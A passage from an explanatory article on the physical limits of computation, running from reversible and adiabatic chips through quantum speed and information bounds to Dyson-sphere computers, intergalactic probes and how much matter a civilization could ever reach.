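Suppose that a step lasting a nanosecond loses kT to friction, that each working element suffers one random error a year, and that correcting an error means erasing 50 bits, which takes about 35kT. A step then uses the least energy when it lasts about 0.03 seconds. It uses about 7 × 10⁻⁸ kT, ten million times less than the Landauer limit.

Most memory is idle at any moment, and idle bits suffer errors too. If there are a thousand idle bits for each working element in this example, the most energy-efficient step shortens to about a millisecond and uses 32 times as much energy. Better shielding helps only gradually, since halving the minimum energy requires cutting the error rate to a quarter.

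### What quantum computing changes

Quantum computers already use reversible gates, because an isolated quantum system evolves reversibly. They also have to uncompute intermediate results, because any left in memory remain entangled with the answer and spoil the interference that quantum algorithms rely on.

A quantum computer can solve some problems in far fewer steps. Searching N unsorted items, for example, takes about √N steps instead of about N. But the Landauer limit is the same for quantum computers, and today's quantum bits are much more prone to error than ordinary bits.

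The surface code, a leading method of quantum error correction, can protect one reliable quantum bit by spreading it over 625 physical ones. Another 624 helper bits check for errors, and the computer measures and resets all of them in every round. At a million rounds a second, that is about 600 million resets a second for each reliable bit. In principle the computer could erase much less, because most checks find no error and their results are predictable. It could compress the results reversibly and erase only what remained, so the minimum erasure again depends on the amount of noise.

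Existing quantum computers use most of their energy elsewhere. Gidney lists the refrigerator, the microwave generators that control the quantum bits, and the conventional computer that identifies errors.

### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Most reversible chips use adiabatic circuits, which change voltages gradually. Connecting a wire of capacitance C abruptly to a supply at voltage V dissipates ½CV² in the circuit's resistance R. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time τ much longer than RC, the loss is about CV² × RC/τ. A ramp that lasts 100 times RC loses a fiftieth as much as an abrupt connection. A resonator, the electrical equivalent of a pendulum, supplies the ramp and recovers the charge afterwards.

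This works fully only if the logic is reversible. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing adiabatic circuits, explains that charge can return to the supply only along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit uncomputes the bit. Slow ramps save a lot of energy even without full reversibility, but full reversibility can still greatly reduce the energy used. For example, if ramps alone save 79 percent of the energy and a fully reversible circuit saves 99 percent, the difference is only 20 percentage points, but the reversible circuit uses one twenty-first as much energy.

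Vaire Computing, a London startup, has published the most prominent recent measurements, from its Ice River chip, which puts reversible logic and a resonator on the same piece of silicon. In an August 2025 test, the chip drew about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 MHz. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy that passes through the logic divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The fraction saved is therefore one minus the inverse of the factor, or 29 percent for the adder and 44 percent for the capacitors.

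These figures are promising but don't show that the chip beats a well-designed conventional one. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the comparison was with an ordinary square-wave supply. That tests the resonator more than the logic. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimized. Competitive performance was a goal for the second chip.

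Vaire's other numbers are simulations or forecasts. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI*, reported that the company's earlier figure of 50 percent came from a simulation of the resonator, and the measured savings were lower. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025) quotes Vaire's forecasts of 99.97 percent recovery with a future mechanical resonator and a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years. Recovering 99.97 percent of the energy would cut energy use by a factor of about 3,300, compared with the 1.41 measured for the adder. A chip 4,000 times as efficient as Blackwell Ultra would still use about 75 times the Landauer minimum for the erasures that a conventional version of its circuits would perform.

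Academic groups have reported larger savings, also in simulation. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) reports that adiabatic circuits could use up to about five times less energy than conventional ones at reduced frequencies. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), reports calculated savings of up to 3.8 times for single gates and 5.3 times for an adder.

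Superconducting circuits lose much less energy to resistance, but they have to be kept cold. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a memory bit made from a single whirlpool of superconducting current. Flipping it at about 4 K (−269 °C) takes an estimated five times the physical minimum energy for that temperature. On Earth, even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K. Including that work makes the total five times the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators need several times more work. A computer in deep space could instead release its heat to the 2.7 K sky.

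#### The case for the approach, and the doubts

Michael Frank worked on reversible test chips at MIT in the 1990s and joined Vaire in 2024. He argues that conventional chips are running out of room to improve because their signals need far more energy than kT to stand out from thermal noise, and the chips lose that energy as heat each time. Frank wrote in 2005 that the supposed limits on efficiency had never been rigorously proven, and that a circuit could avoid them by recovering nearly all of its signal energy. In a later article, quoted in Slashdot's *Can We Surpass Moore's Law With Reversible Computing?*, he calls reversible computing the only way the laws of physics allow efficiency to keep improving far into the future.

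Speed is an obvious difficulty. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. That figure refers to power, since each operation loses half as much energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two slow chips can therefore do as much work as one fast chip on half the power, but the customer has to buy both. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, raised the same problems of speed and cost, and told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream. Transistors also leak current while they wait, so below a certain speed, slowing a real chip further increases the energy lost per operation, even without random errors. Kahn adds that extra components and longer circuit paths reduced the savings of the MIT chips.

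Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thinks the main obstacle has been the power supply. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), he counts about a dozen programmes that built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none of the programmes led to a commercial product. A reversible chip has almost as much energy flowing through it as a conventional one. The power supply has to store and return that energy every cycle, and the inductors that do this lose too much of it.

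DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of electrons instead of a magnetic field. He calculates that a single layer could power a small chip that controls quantum bits at 4 K, but that a leading AI chip would need hundreds of layers. He told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still faced a challenge. Measurements so far show that a chip can recycle some of its energy, but are far from showing that a whole computer can run below the Landauer limit.

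### Operations and errors

A civilization with mature reversible hardware could reduce the energy per operation as far as its error rate and its willingness to compute slowly allowed. But it would still have to remove the entropy that errors introduce, at the bit-for-bit rate that Bennett and colleagues give, which no program or gate design can improve.

The two rocks at 400 K and 200 K had about 10²⁵ bits of negentropy between them. If every operation erased a bit, they could support 10²⁵ operations. With reversible computing, they could support about 2 × 10³⁸, assuming one error in every 10¹⁵ steps and 50 bits to correct each error. Reversible computing therefore means that energy no longer sets a fixed limit on the number of operations, though negentropy still limits the number of errors that can be corrected.

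## How fast and how densely can matter compute?

Even a reversible computer needs time for every operation and room for every bit, and physics limits how little of each it can use.

### The quantum speed limit

A computer has completed a step when a perfect measurement could tell its new state apart from the old one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

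t = πħ / 2E,

where E is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have.

Energy limits how fast a system can change because a quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state changes as these oscillations drift out of step. The fastest case is an equal combination of zero energy and energy 2E. After πħ/(2E) seconds, the upper level has gained half a cycle on the lower one and the system is in a distinct state. After the same time again, it returns to its original state. An older bound used the spread of energies instead of the average, so it did not rule out that a system with little energy but a huge spread could change arbitrarily fast.

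A system that only alternates between two states computes very little. A system moving through a long sequence of distinct states can change state at most half as fast, so each extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second. Dividing the energy among many processors slows each one in proportion and leaves the total rate unchanged.

Real systems will generally fall short of the bound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies which systems can reach it exactly. It rules out any system with a nonzero chance of being in each of its possible states, which is the condition thermal noise would produce.

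The number of operations a computer performs can also differ from the number of distinct states it passes through. Stephen Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) describes a quantum computer whose position in its program is a superposition, spread over a stretch as long as the program itself. As the superposition moves along, it overlaps heavily with where it was a moment before, so the machine passes through only about three distinct states however many operations it performs. The whole program takes roughly as long as flipping one bit. The design uses an extra quantum bit for each step as a clock. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can hold information or how fast signals can travel. The usual figures, including those below, assume that each operation needs a new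 state.

### How much information fits in a given space

Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that an object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits.

Bekenstein derived his limit on an object's entropy by imagining the object being dropped into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, but the hole gains energy, and its entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, goes up. If the object held too much entropy for its size and energy, total entropy would fall, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Under this limit, a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere (R = 6.2 centimetres) can hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

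In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein stresses that E must include the energy of every part of the system. The physicist Don Page had suggested a counterexample, a sphere divided by n concentric, perfectly conducting shells. A single photon inside could be in any of about 3n states, so adding shells seems to add information without adding energy. Bekenstein replied that the shells can conduct only if they contain charged particles. Their mass raises the entropy limit to more than 2n⁴, whereas the photon's entropy is only ln(3n) in the same units.

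The bound holds for isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. A looser limit, the holographic bound, also covers objects with strong gravity and depends only on surface area. It allows about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits for the litre sphere, so it matters only for objects that are almost compact enough to be black holes.

Horacio Casini later proved a precise version of Bekenstein's bound, based on how well an observer confined to a region can distinguish the region's contents from empty space. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call this version widely accepted but question whether it limits every kind of information. In the communication channel they studied, ordinary bits and quantum bits stayed within the bound. "Zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource, exceeded it unless both the sender and the receiver had limited space and energy. This exception makes no practical difference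 for storing data or running programs.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies these limits to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing this by πħ/2 gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd estimated the memory from how much entropy a kilogram could really have in that space, rather than from Bekenstein's bound. He assumed all of it had turned into radiation, which would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and could hold 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, about 75 billion times fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows. Each bit could flip more than 10¹⁹ times a second.

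Lloyd explains why nobody could build this machine. Nearly all of an ordinary computer's energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. Releasing that energy would turn the computer into something like a thermonuclear explosion, and no one knows how to control such an explosion so that it runs a program.

Errors would also make the laptop unworkable. It can remove them only by radiating heat from its surface, so it can tolerate at most about one error in every 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output, and would use energy equal to its own mass-energy in under a nanosecond.

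Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter that stays solid could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This assumes that each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei stores one bit, and that the natural electrical forces between particles can flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second. Even this machine would be awkward to use, since reading out its memory at a trillion bits a second would take about 300,000 years.

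Another reason today's chips are far from the quantum limit is that each logic gate moves millions of electrons, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025). By the Margolus–Levitin formula, the energy that Blackwell Ultra uses for one operation would be enough to flip a bit in 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds. Quantum gates run at the limit only if E, the energy in the formula, includes just the energy of the interaction that flips the bit. That energy is tiny, so the gates are slow.

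### The whole universe as a computer

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same reasoning to everything that light has had time to reach us from. Take the density of matter as ρ and the age of the universe as t. The energy within a distance ct is roughly ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far:

ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations.

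If all the matter in the observable universe turned into radiation, it could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. Counting information stored in gravity raises this to 10¹²⁰, though Lloyd warns that a firm answer needs a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists don't have. By his deliberately high estimate, computers had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations in total by 2001.

Lloyd interprets the numbers in three ways. They are the most that all the matter in the universe could have computed since the Big Bang, and the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe exactly. They also measure how much the universe has computed, if one regards its history as a computation, and this is the interpretation he considers controversial. None of the three is a forecast, because the calculation covers the past and includes matter that no civilization could ever collect.

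### Getting the heat out

Heat limits machines made of ordinary matter much more tightly than quantum mechanics does. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but has to shed it through its surface. A solid computer the size of the Earth, radiating at 300 K, could give off 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts. If every operation erased a bit, the Landauer limit would allow it 8 × 10³⁷ operations a second, or about one per atom every 50,000 years.

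Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, derived how a computer's maximum total speed, in steps per second, grows with its size. If the computer erases at every step, its maximum speed is proportional to its surface area A, so most of the interior could be idle without lowering that maximum. A reversible computer can go faster because its steps produce less heat when they are slower. If V is the volume and each part takes ν steps a second, the heat per step is proportional to ν and the total heat per second to Vν². The surface can remove heat in proportion to A, so ν can be at most proportional to √(A/V), and the total speed Vν to √(AV). Doubling the radius then multiplies the maximum speed by 5.7, compared with 4 for the erasing computer and 8 if heat didn't matter.

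Gravity removes this advantage at astronomical sizes. A computer close to collapsing into a black hole must be a hollow shell, and Earley finds that its speed eventually grows only in proportion to its radius, whether or not it is reversible.

*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) combines heat and the quantum limit in one rule: the speed of a reversible computer can grow only as the square root of the product of its heat output and its mass-energy. More mass helps because the work can be divided among more parts, each running slowly.

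### A computer around the Sun

A civilization with a star has plenty of power and can spread its computer out to cool it. Astronomers call a structure that captures a star's whole output a Dyson sphere, after Freeman Dyson. It would have to be a swarm of satellites, since a rigid shell would be unstable, but the calculations are easier for a thin shell.

The Sun gives off L = 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. In a steady state the shell has to radiate all of it, so its radius R and temperature T must satisfy

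L = 4πR²σT⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units. At 300 K, R comes to 1.7 AU (an AU, or astronomical unit, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Dividing L by kT ln 2 gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) arrives at about 10⁴⁷ for a similar structure.

A colder shell erases more bits per joule but has to be far larger. A shell at 50 K erases only six times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K, but its radius is 62 AU, which is 36 times as large, and its area is about 1,300 times as large.

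*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) makes two small corrections to the simple formula. Thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat passed to a bath at the same temperature, which multiplies the rate by 4/3. Sunlight also brings in some entropy, which lowers the rate by about 5 percent for a shell at 300 K. With both corrections, the rate is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

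Wright shows that the rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of the shell's mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 percent. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) puts the maximum for the Sun near 10⁴⁹ operations a second, for a shell almost as cold as the cosmic background. That shell would need more than a hundred million times the area of a shell at 300 K. A civilization short of building material would do better with a small, hot swarm close to the star.

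Robert Bradbury proposed nesting several shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it, a design he called a Matrioshka brain. Wright finds no benefit in this at the Landauer limit. The total number of erasures depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell, so an inner shell only performs erasures that the outer one could have done. Nesting can help less efficient computers, whose energy use per operation doesn't depend on temperature. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could use the same energy about three and a half times.

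The shell at 1.7 AU could perform far more steps with the same power if it computed reversibly. Suppose it has the mass of the Earth, which would make it about three millimetres thick, and each working element takes a million atoms. It would then have about 10⁴⁴ elements. If a step lasting a nanosecond loses kT to friction, as in the earlier example, the Sun's power allows each element about one step per microsecond. The whole shell then performs about 10⁵⁰ steps a second, some 700 times the number of erasures the same power would allow. If each element makes one error per year and correcting it erases 50 bits, error correction uses only about a billionth of the power. The number of elements and the friction in each limit the computer's speed.

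### Signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a large computer have to wait for data from one another. The table shows how long a program would take if computation were instantaneous and the program needed a million rounds of communication, each lasting as long as light takes to cross the machine.

| Computer | Light crosses it in | A million rounds take |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's laptop, 10 cm | 0.3 nanoseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
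| Earth-sized | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours |
| Shell at 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 54 years |
| Shell at 62 AU | 17 hours | 2,000 years |
| Galaxy-sized, 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

The colder shell around the Sun therefore erases six times as many bits but takes 36 times as long to consult itself.

How much communication delay matters depends on the task. It has very little effect on testing a vast number of possible keys to a cipher, because each processor can test its own share and report only a success. It also has little effect on a weather simulation, since each patch of air directly affects only its neighbours. But a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before gains nothing from a larger machine. Delay is most limiting for tasks that need data from the whole machine at each step. A mind whose parts had to exchange questions and answers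 ten times a second could be no more than 15,000 kilometres across.

Even Lloyd's laptop has this problem, because each of its bits could flip about 10¹⁰ times while a signal crossed the case. Making the computer smaller shortens the wait. As an extreme case, Lloyd considers a kilogram squeezed into a black hole 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres across. It would hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits but perform as many operations a second as the laptop, and a signal could travel around it in less time than a bit takes to flip. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether a black hole can run a program.

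At the largest scales, galaxy clusters will lose all contact with one another. According to Sandberg and colleagues, this would hardly matter to a civilization that valued the happiness of separate communities, but it would matter a great deal to one that valued knowledge shared by everyone.

### Which limit binds

Energy limits a civilization that erases bits and runs on a fixed store of fuel, because the store determines how many bits it can ever erase. If the civilization draws on a star instead, it has a steady supply of energy, and its difficulty is getting rid of heat. Adding radiating area beyond the first complete shell around the star helps very little.

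With good reversible hardware, matter becomes scarcer than power. An Earth mass has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so it can hold about 10⁵⁰ bits at one bit per atom, and every atom used for storage is unavailable for processing. A civilization that stores long records or many minds would therefore run out of memory first, while one that mostly calculates would run short of processors.

The quantum speed limit would rarely be what limits computation. By Lloyd's estimate, an Earth mass of solid matter could perform about 6 × 10⁶⁴ operations a second, more than 10¹⁴ times the rate of the reversible shell. Distance can be the tightest limit, but only for work that the civilization cannot divide into nearly independent pieces.

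## How much matter and energy could a civilization reach?

A civilization that runs short of matter or power around its own star can collect more from elsewhere, but it cannot reach everything it can see. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 400 billion galaxies lie in the region visible from Earth. A spacecraft leaving today could reach at most about 20 billion of them, even at almost the speed of light.

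### Why most visible galaxies are out of reach

Space keeps stretching ahead of a traveller, so it helps to measure progress in today's distances, which stay roughly fixed for each galaxy. In a short time dt, light still crosses a distance c dt, but once the scale factor has grown to a, that counts as only c dt/a on today's map. The farthest that light leaving now can ever get is therefore

D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today onwards without end.

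Under a cosmological constant, the scale factor a grows as e^(Ht). Each time a doubles, light covers half as much comoving distance per year, so the total comoving distance D it can cover never exceeds c/H. If a grew only in proportion to time, D would grow without limit and light would eventually reach any galaxy.

Ord calculates that D, the radius of the reachable universe, is 16.5 billion light years. Krauss and Starkman's figure of 18 billion is slightly larger, partly because they left out the matter that still adds to the expansion rate. The observable universe, which includes everything whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The reachable universe therefore has less than 5 percent of the volume of the observable one. A galaxy is already out of reach if its light arrives stretched by more than a factor of 2.8.

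Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away are receding faster than light, but light from Earth can still reach the nearer ones because it passes into regions that are themselves moving away from Earth. Nothing can go farther than 8.2 billion light years and return, so only about 2 billion galaxies could send anything back.

### What delay and low speed cost

The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light year every year. That puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. By Ord's figures, longer delays would leave roughly these shares of the galaxies that are reachable today:

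| Delay before setting out | Share still reachable |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

A craft that travels at a constant fraction f of the speed of light gets f times as far as light does, so the number of galaxies it can reach is proportional to f³. At 10 percent of the speed of light, it could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as light could. A civilization traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light could make up for a ten-million-year delay by raising its speed to 90.06 percent.

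A craft must accelerate repeatedly to keep a constant speed, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. This slowing can cut a slow craft's reach by up to half. A craft slower than about 0.2 percent of the speed of light could not escape the Milky Way from Earth's position.

### Could one star launch probes to every galaxy?

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilization could start settling every galaxy within reach using a few hours of the Sun's energy output. It would send probes that build copies of themselves from material they find on arrival. Those copies would spread from star to star, so only one working probe has to reach each galaxy.

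The power would come from a swarm of mirrors built from material mined on Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels would run the first mines, and each new batch of mirrors would power faster mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this process would dismantle the planet in 31 years. Electromagnetic guns would then fire the probes, which would coast to their targets and brake with rockets.

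| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass for a 30-gram payload | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Farthest target, in light years | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Bright galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
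| Sun's output needed | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Sun's output for a 500-tonne payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

These times assume that the mirrors capture a third of the Sun's light and that the guns are 50 percent efficient.

The 30-gram payload is based on an analogy with living things. An acorn can weigh a gram, and it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn has soil, water and air, and it doesn't have to build a rocket. Nobody has designed a machine that light that could copy itself on an asteroid. As an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg use 500 tonnes, the weight of a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. The energy needed is then thousands of years of sunlight, which is still a short time compared with the delays in the earlier table. However, each fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes at launch.

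**Launch.** A gun that accelerated a probe to 80 percent of the speed of light at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 60 million kilometres long, two-fifths of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest lasers or particle beams as alternatives. The six hours are a measure of the energy needed, not the time a launch would take, since launching 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours would mean firing 70,000 a second.

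**Slowing down.** A probe has to carry the fuel it brakes with. If its exhaust leaves at speed u, the change in speed it can achieve is

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₀ is its mass before braking and m₁ its mass afterwards. For the fusion rocket u is 8.4 percent of the speed of light, so each kilogram delivered needs about 450 tonnes at launch. An exhaust 10 percent slower would make the probe more than four times as heavy. Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of the two weakest parts of their design. They also assume that fuel makes up 95 percent of the rocket and that the rocket consumes its own engine as it goes. By the time the probe is down to one kilogram, the engine can weigh no more than 50 grams.

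The fuel must also last for the whole trip. Tritium, one of the two fusion fuels in the calculation, has a half-life of about 12 years, but helium-3 is stable and could replace it with little loss of energy. The problem is harder to fix for the fission rocket, because uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years and less than 2 percent would remain after five billion years. A magnetic sail, which brakes against a galaxy's magnetic field, would avoid the problem if it worked at these speeds.

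**Dust.** At 99 percent of the speed of light, a probe hits a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. Armstrong and Sandberg get about 31 for the longest trips and round it up to 40. The formula is exponential, so ten times as much dust would raise the number for those trips to nearly 10¹⁵ per galaxy, although galaxies a tenth as far away would still need only 31 each. They consider their dust estimate the design's other weak point. Dust is also much denser inside galaxies, so the probes might have to start from a staging post outside the Milky Way.

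The assumed cross-section of one square centimetre for every probe is harder to defend. A 15-tonne probe that narrow would be 150 kilometres long if it were as dense as water. A probe one metre across would have hundreds of dangerous collisions on the longest journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out shielding to be cautious, but the heavier probes would need it.

There is therefore a strong case that energy is no obstacle, but a much weaker one that a probe could arrive intact and stop. A civilization could avoid some of these problems by travelling in stages between neighbouring galaxies, which are typically a few million light years apart. On shorter trips a probe would meet less dust and its fuel would decay less, but the stops would take time, and some distant galaxies would move out of reach.

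### What is out there

Sandberg and colleagues estimated how much matter lies within the range of these three kinds of probe, and within 100 megaparsecs (326 million light years) of home. All masses are in kilograms.

| | Within 100 Mpc | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets and other solid bodies | 3.9 × 10⁴² | 7.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Stars, white dwarfs and neutron stars | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ |
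| Black holes | 8.3 × 10⁴³ | 1.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁴⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Gas between stars | 8.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Gas between galaxies | 4.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁴⁹ | 5.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁵¹ |
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁵¹ | 1.9 × 10⁵² |
| Total | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ | 2.3 × 10⁵² |

Dark matter makes up 85 percent of the matter, and nobody knows what it consists of or how to handle it. Sandberg and colleagues think it might serve as fuel if its particles can annihilate one another, but not as material for computers. The gas between galaxies accounts for another 14 percent, and it is so thin that a cube as wide as the Sun contains about one kilogram of it.

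That leaves about 1 percent in forms that a civilization could plausibly use, nearly all of it in stars and the gas between them. A civilization traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 10²⁰ solar masses of this usable matter. Planets and asteroids, the easiest material to build with, make up about one part in 80,000 of the total.

The matter in the first column won't all stay together. The table assumes average density, but by a criterion that Sandberg and colleagues cite, gravity can hold a region together against the universe's expansion only if the region is now about 20 times as dense as average.

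### Turning mass into usable energy

A civilization's energy supply depends on how much of this mass it can convert.

| Process | Share of mass released as energy |
|---|---|
| A Sun-like star shining for its lifetime | 0.07% |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.09% |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 0.4% |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.7% |
| Matter spiralling into a non-rotating black hole | 5.7% |
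| Matter spiralling into a black hole at maximum spin | 42% |
| Hawking radiation from a black hole | Up to 100% |

Stars turn little of their mass into light. A star like the Sun burns only about a tenth of its hydrogen. The smallest stars eventually burn nearly all of theirs, but even they lose well under 1 percent of their mass as light. If a civilization can extract energy only by fusion, the light that Sun-like stars emit before it arrives is about a tenth of the energy it could have obtained from them. If it can use black holes, which can release much more energy from the same mass, the lost light is a negligible share.

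Matter falling towards a black hole forms a spinning disc, where friction heats it until it glows, and a civilization could collect that light. The rest of the mass goes into the hole and comes out only as Hawking radiation, the faint thermal glow that makes black holes evaporate. A hole as heavy as the Sun emits about 10⁻²⁸ watts, far too little to be useful. According to Krauss and Starkman, the usable power falls further as a hole grows.

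Small black holes are much brighter. One of a million tonnes would emit hundreds of trillions of watts and last for centuries, or longer if its owners kept adding matter. But it would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton, which would make it very hard to feed, and nobody knows how to make one. Annihilating matter with antimatter also converts all their mass into energy, but antimatter doesn't occur naturally in bulk, and making it takes at least as much energy as annihilating it releases.

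### Could a civilization haul matter home?

Expansion will eventually cut distant settlements off from one another, so a civilization that wanted a large store of matter and energy in one place would have to gather it before then. Gravity alone won't do this. Krauss and Starkman show that in a universe like ours any mass, however large, can pull in matter only from a limited region, because expansion overcomes gravity at larger distances.

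Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much a civilization could bring back with the best possible rocket, one that turns matter entirely into light and uses the light as exhaust. Matter at distance r recedes at a speed v of about H₀r, where H₀ is today's expansion rate, and the rocket has to cancel that motion. The fraction of the mass left at the end is

√[(1 − v/c) / (1 + v/c)].

The civilization can bring home 58 percent of the matter receding at half the speed of light. Of all the matter out to the distance where matter recedes at the speed of light, it keeps 35 percent and burns the rest as fuel. The matter it keeps has about 12,400 times the mass of its home supercluster, assuming the supercluster is 50 megaparsecs in radius and 20 times as dense as average.

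However, somebody must first travel out to start the rockets, and the universe keeps expanding during that trip. Allowing for this cuts the share that gets home to 7.7 percent, or about 2,700 times the mass of the supercluster. Nothing can return from beyond 8.2 billion light years, which matches Ord's limit for a round trip.

Even the lower figure is optimistic. It is based on the assumptions that the outbound craft travel at the speed of light and that the cargo needs no fuel to stop when it arrives, and it leaves out the extra speed needed because the universe's expansion accelerates during the return trip. The largest assumption is that dark matter and thin gas can serve as fuel and cargo. If they can't, Sandberg and colleagues say, the amount collected falls about a hundredfold, and pulling galaxies out of their clusters uses up much of the energy. They still think a civilization could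 increase its long-term supply by a few orders of magnitude.

*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) considers a less demanding method, in which each star's own light provides the energy to move it. If all the Sun's output went into motion, the Sun would reach 1.2 percent of the speed of light in a billion years. With a simple mirror, it would reach less than a hundredth of that speed, because light carries little momentum. Reaching the higher speed would also require expelling some of the star's mass, and Hooper does not specify how to do this.

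The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass, because heavy stars would burn out on the way and very light ones would accelerate too slowly to escape the expansion. With a top speed of 10 percent of the speed of light, a civilization could collect stars from as far as about 50 megaparsecs away. Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now, it would have several thousand times as much starlight as the Local Group would otherwise provide.

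Loeb (2018) objects in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* that no known technology can move stars, and that Sun-like stars shine for only about ten billion years. The second point matters less to a civilization that can drop burnt-out stars into black holes for energy. Loeb proposes that the civilization move instead to a rich cluster of galaxies that gravity already holds together. The Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, has about a thousand galaxies. A ship at 10 percent of the speed of light would reach it in roughly 500 million years, which makes this the easiest of the three plans.

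### If dark energy is not constant

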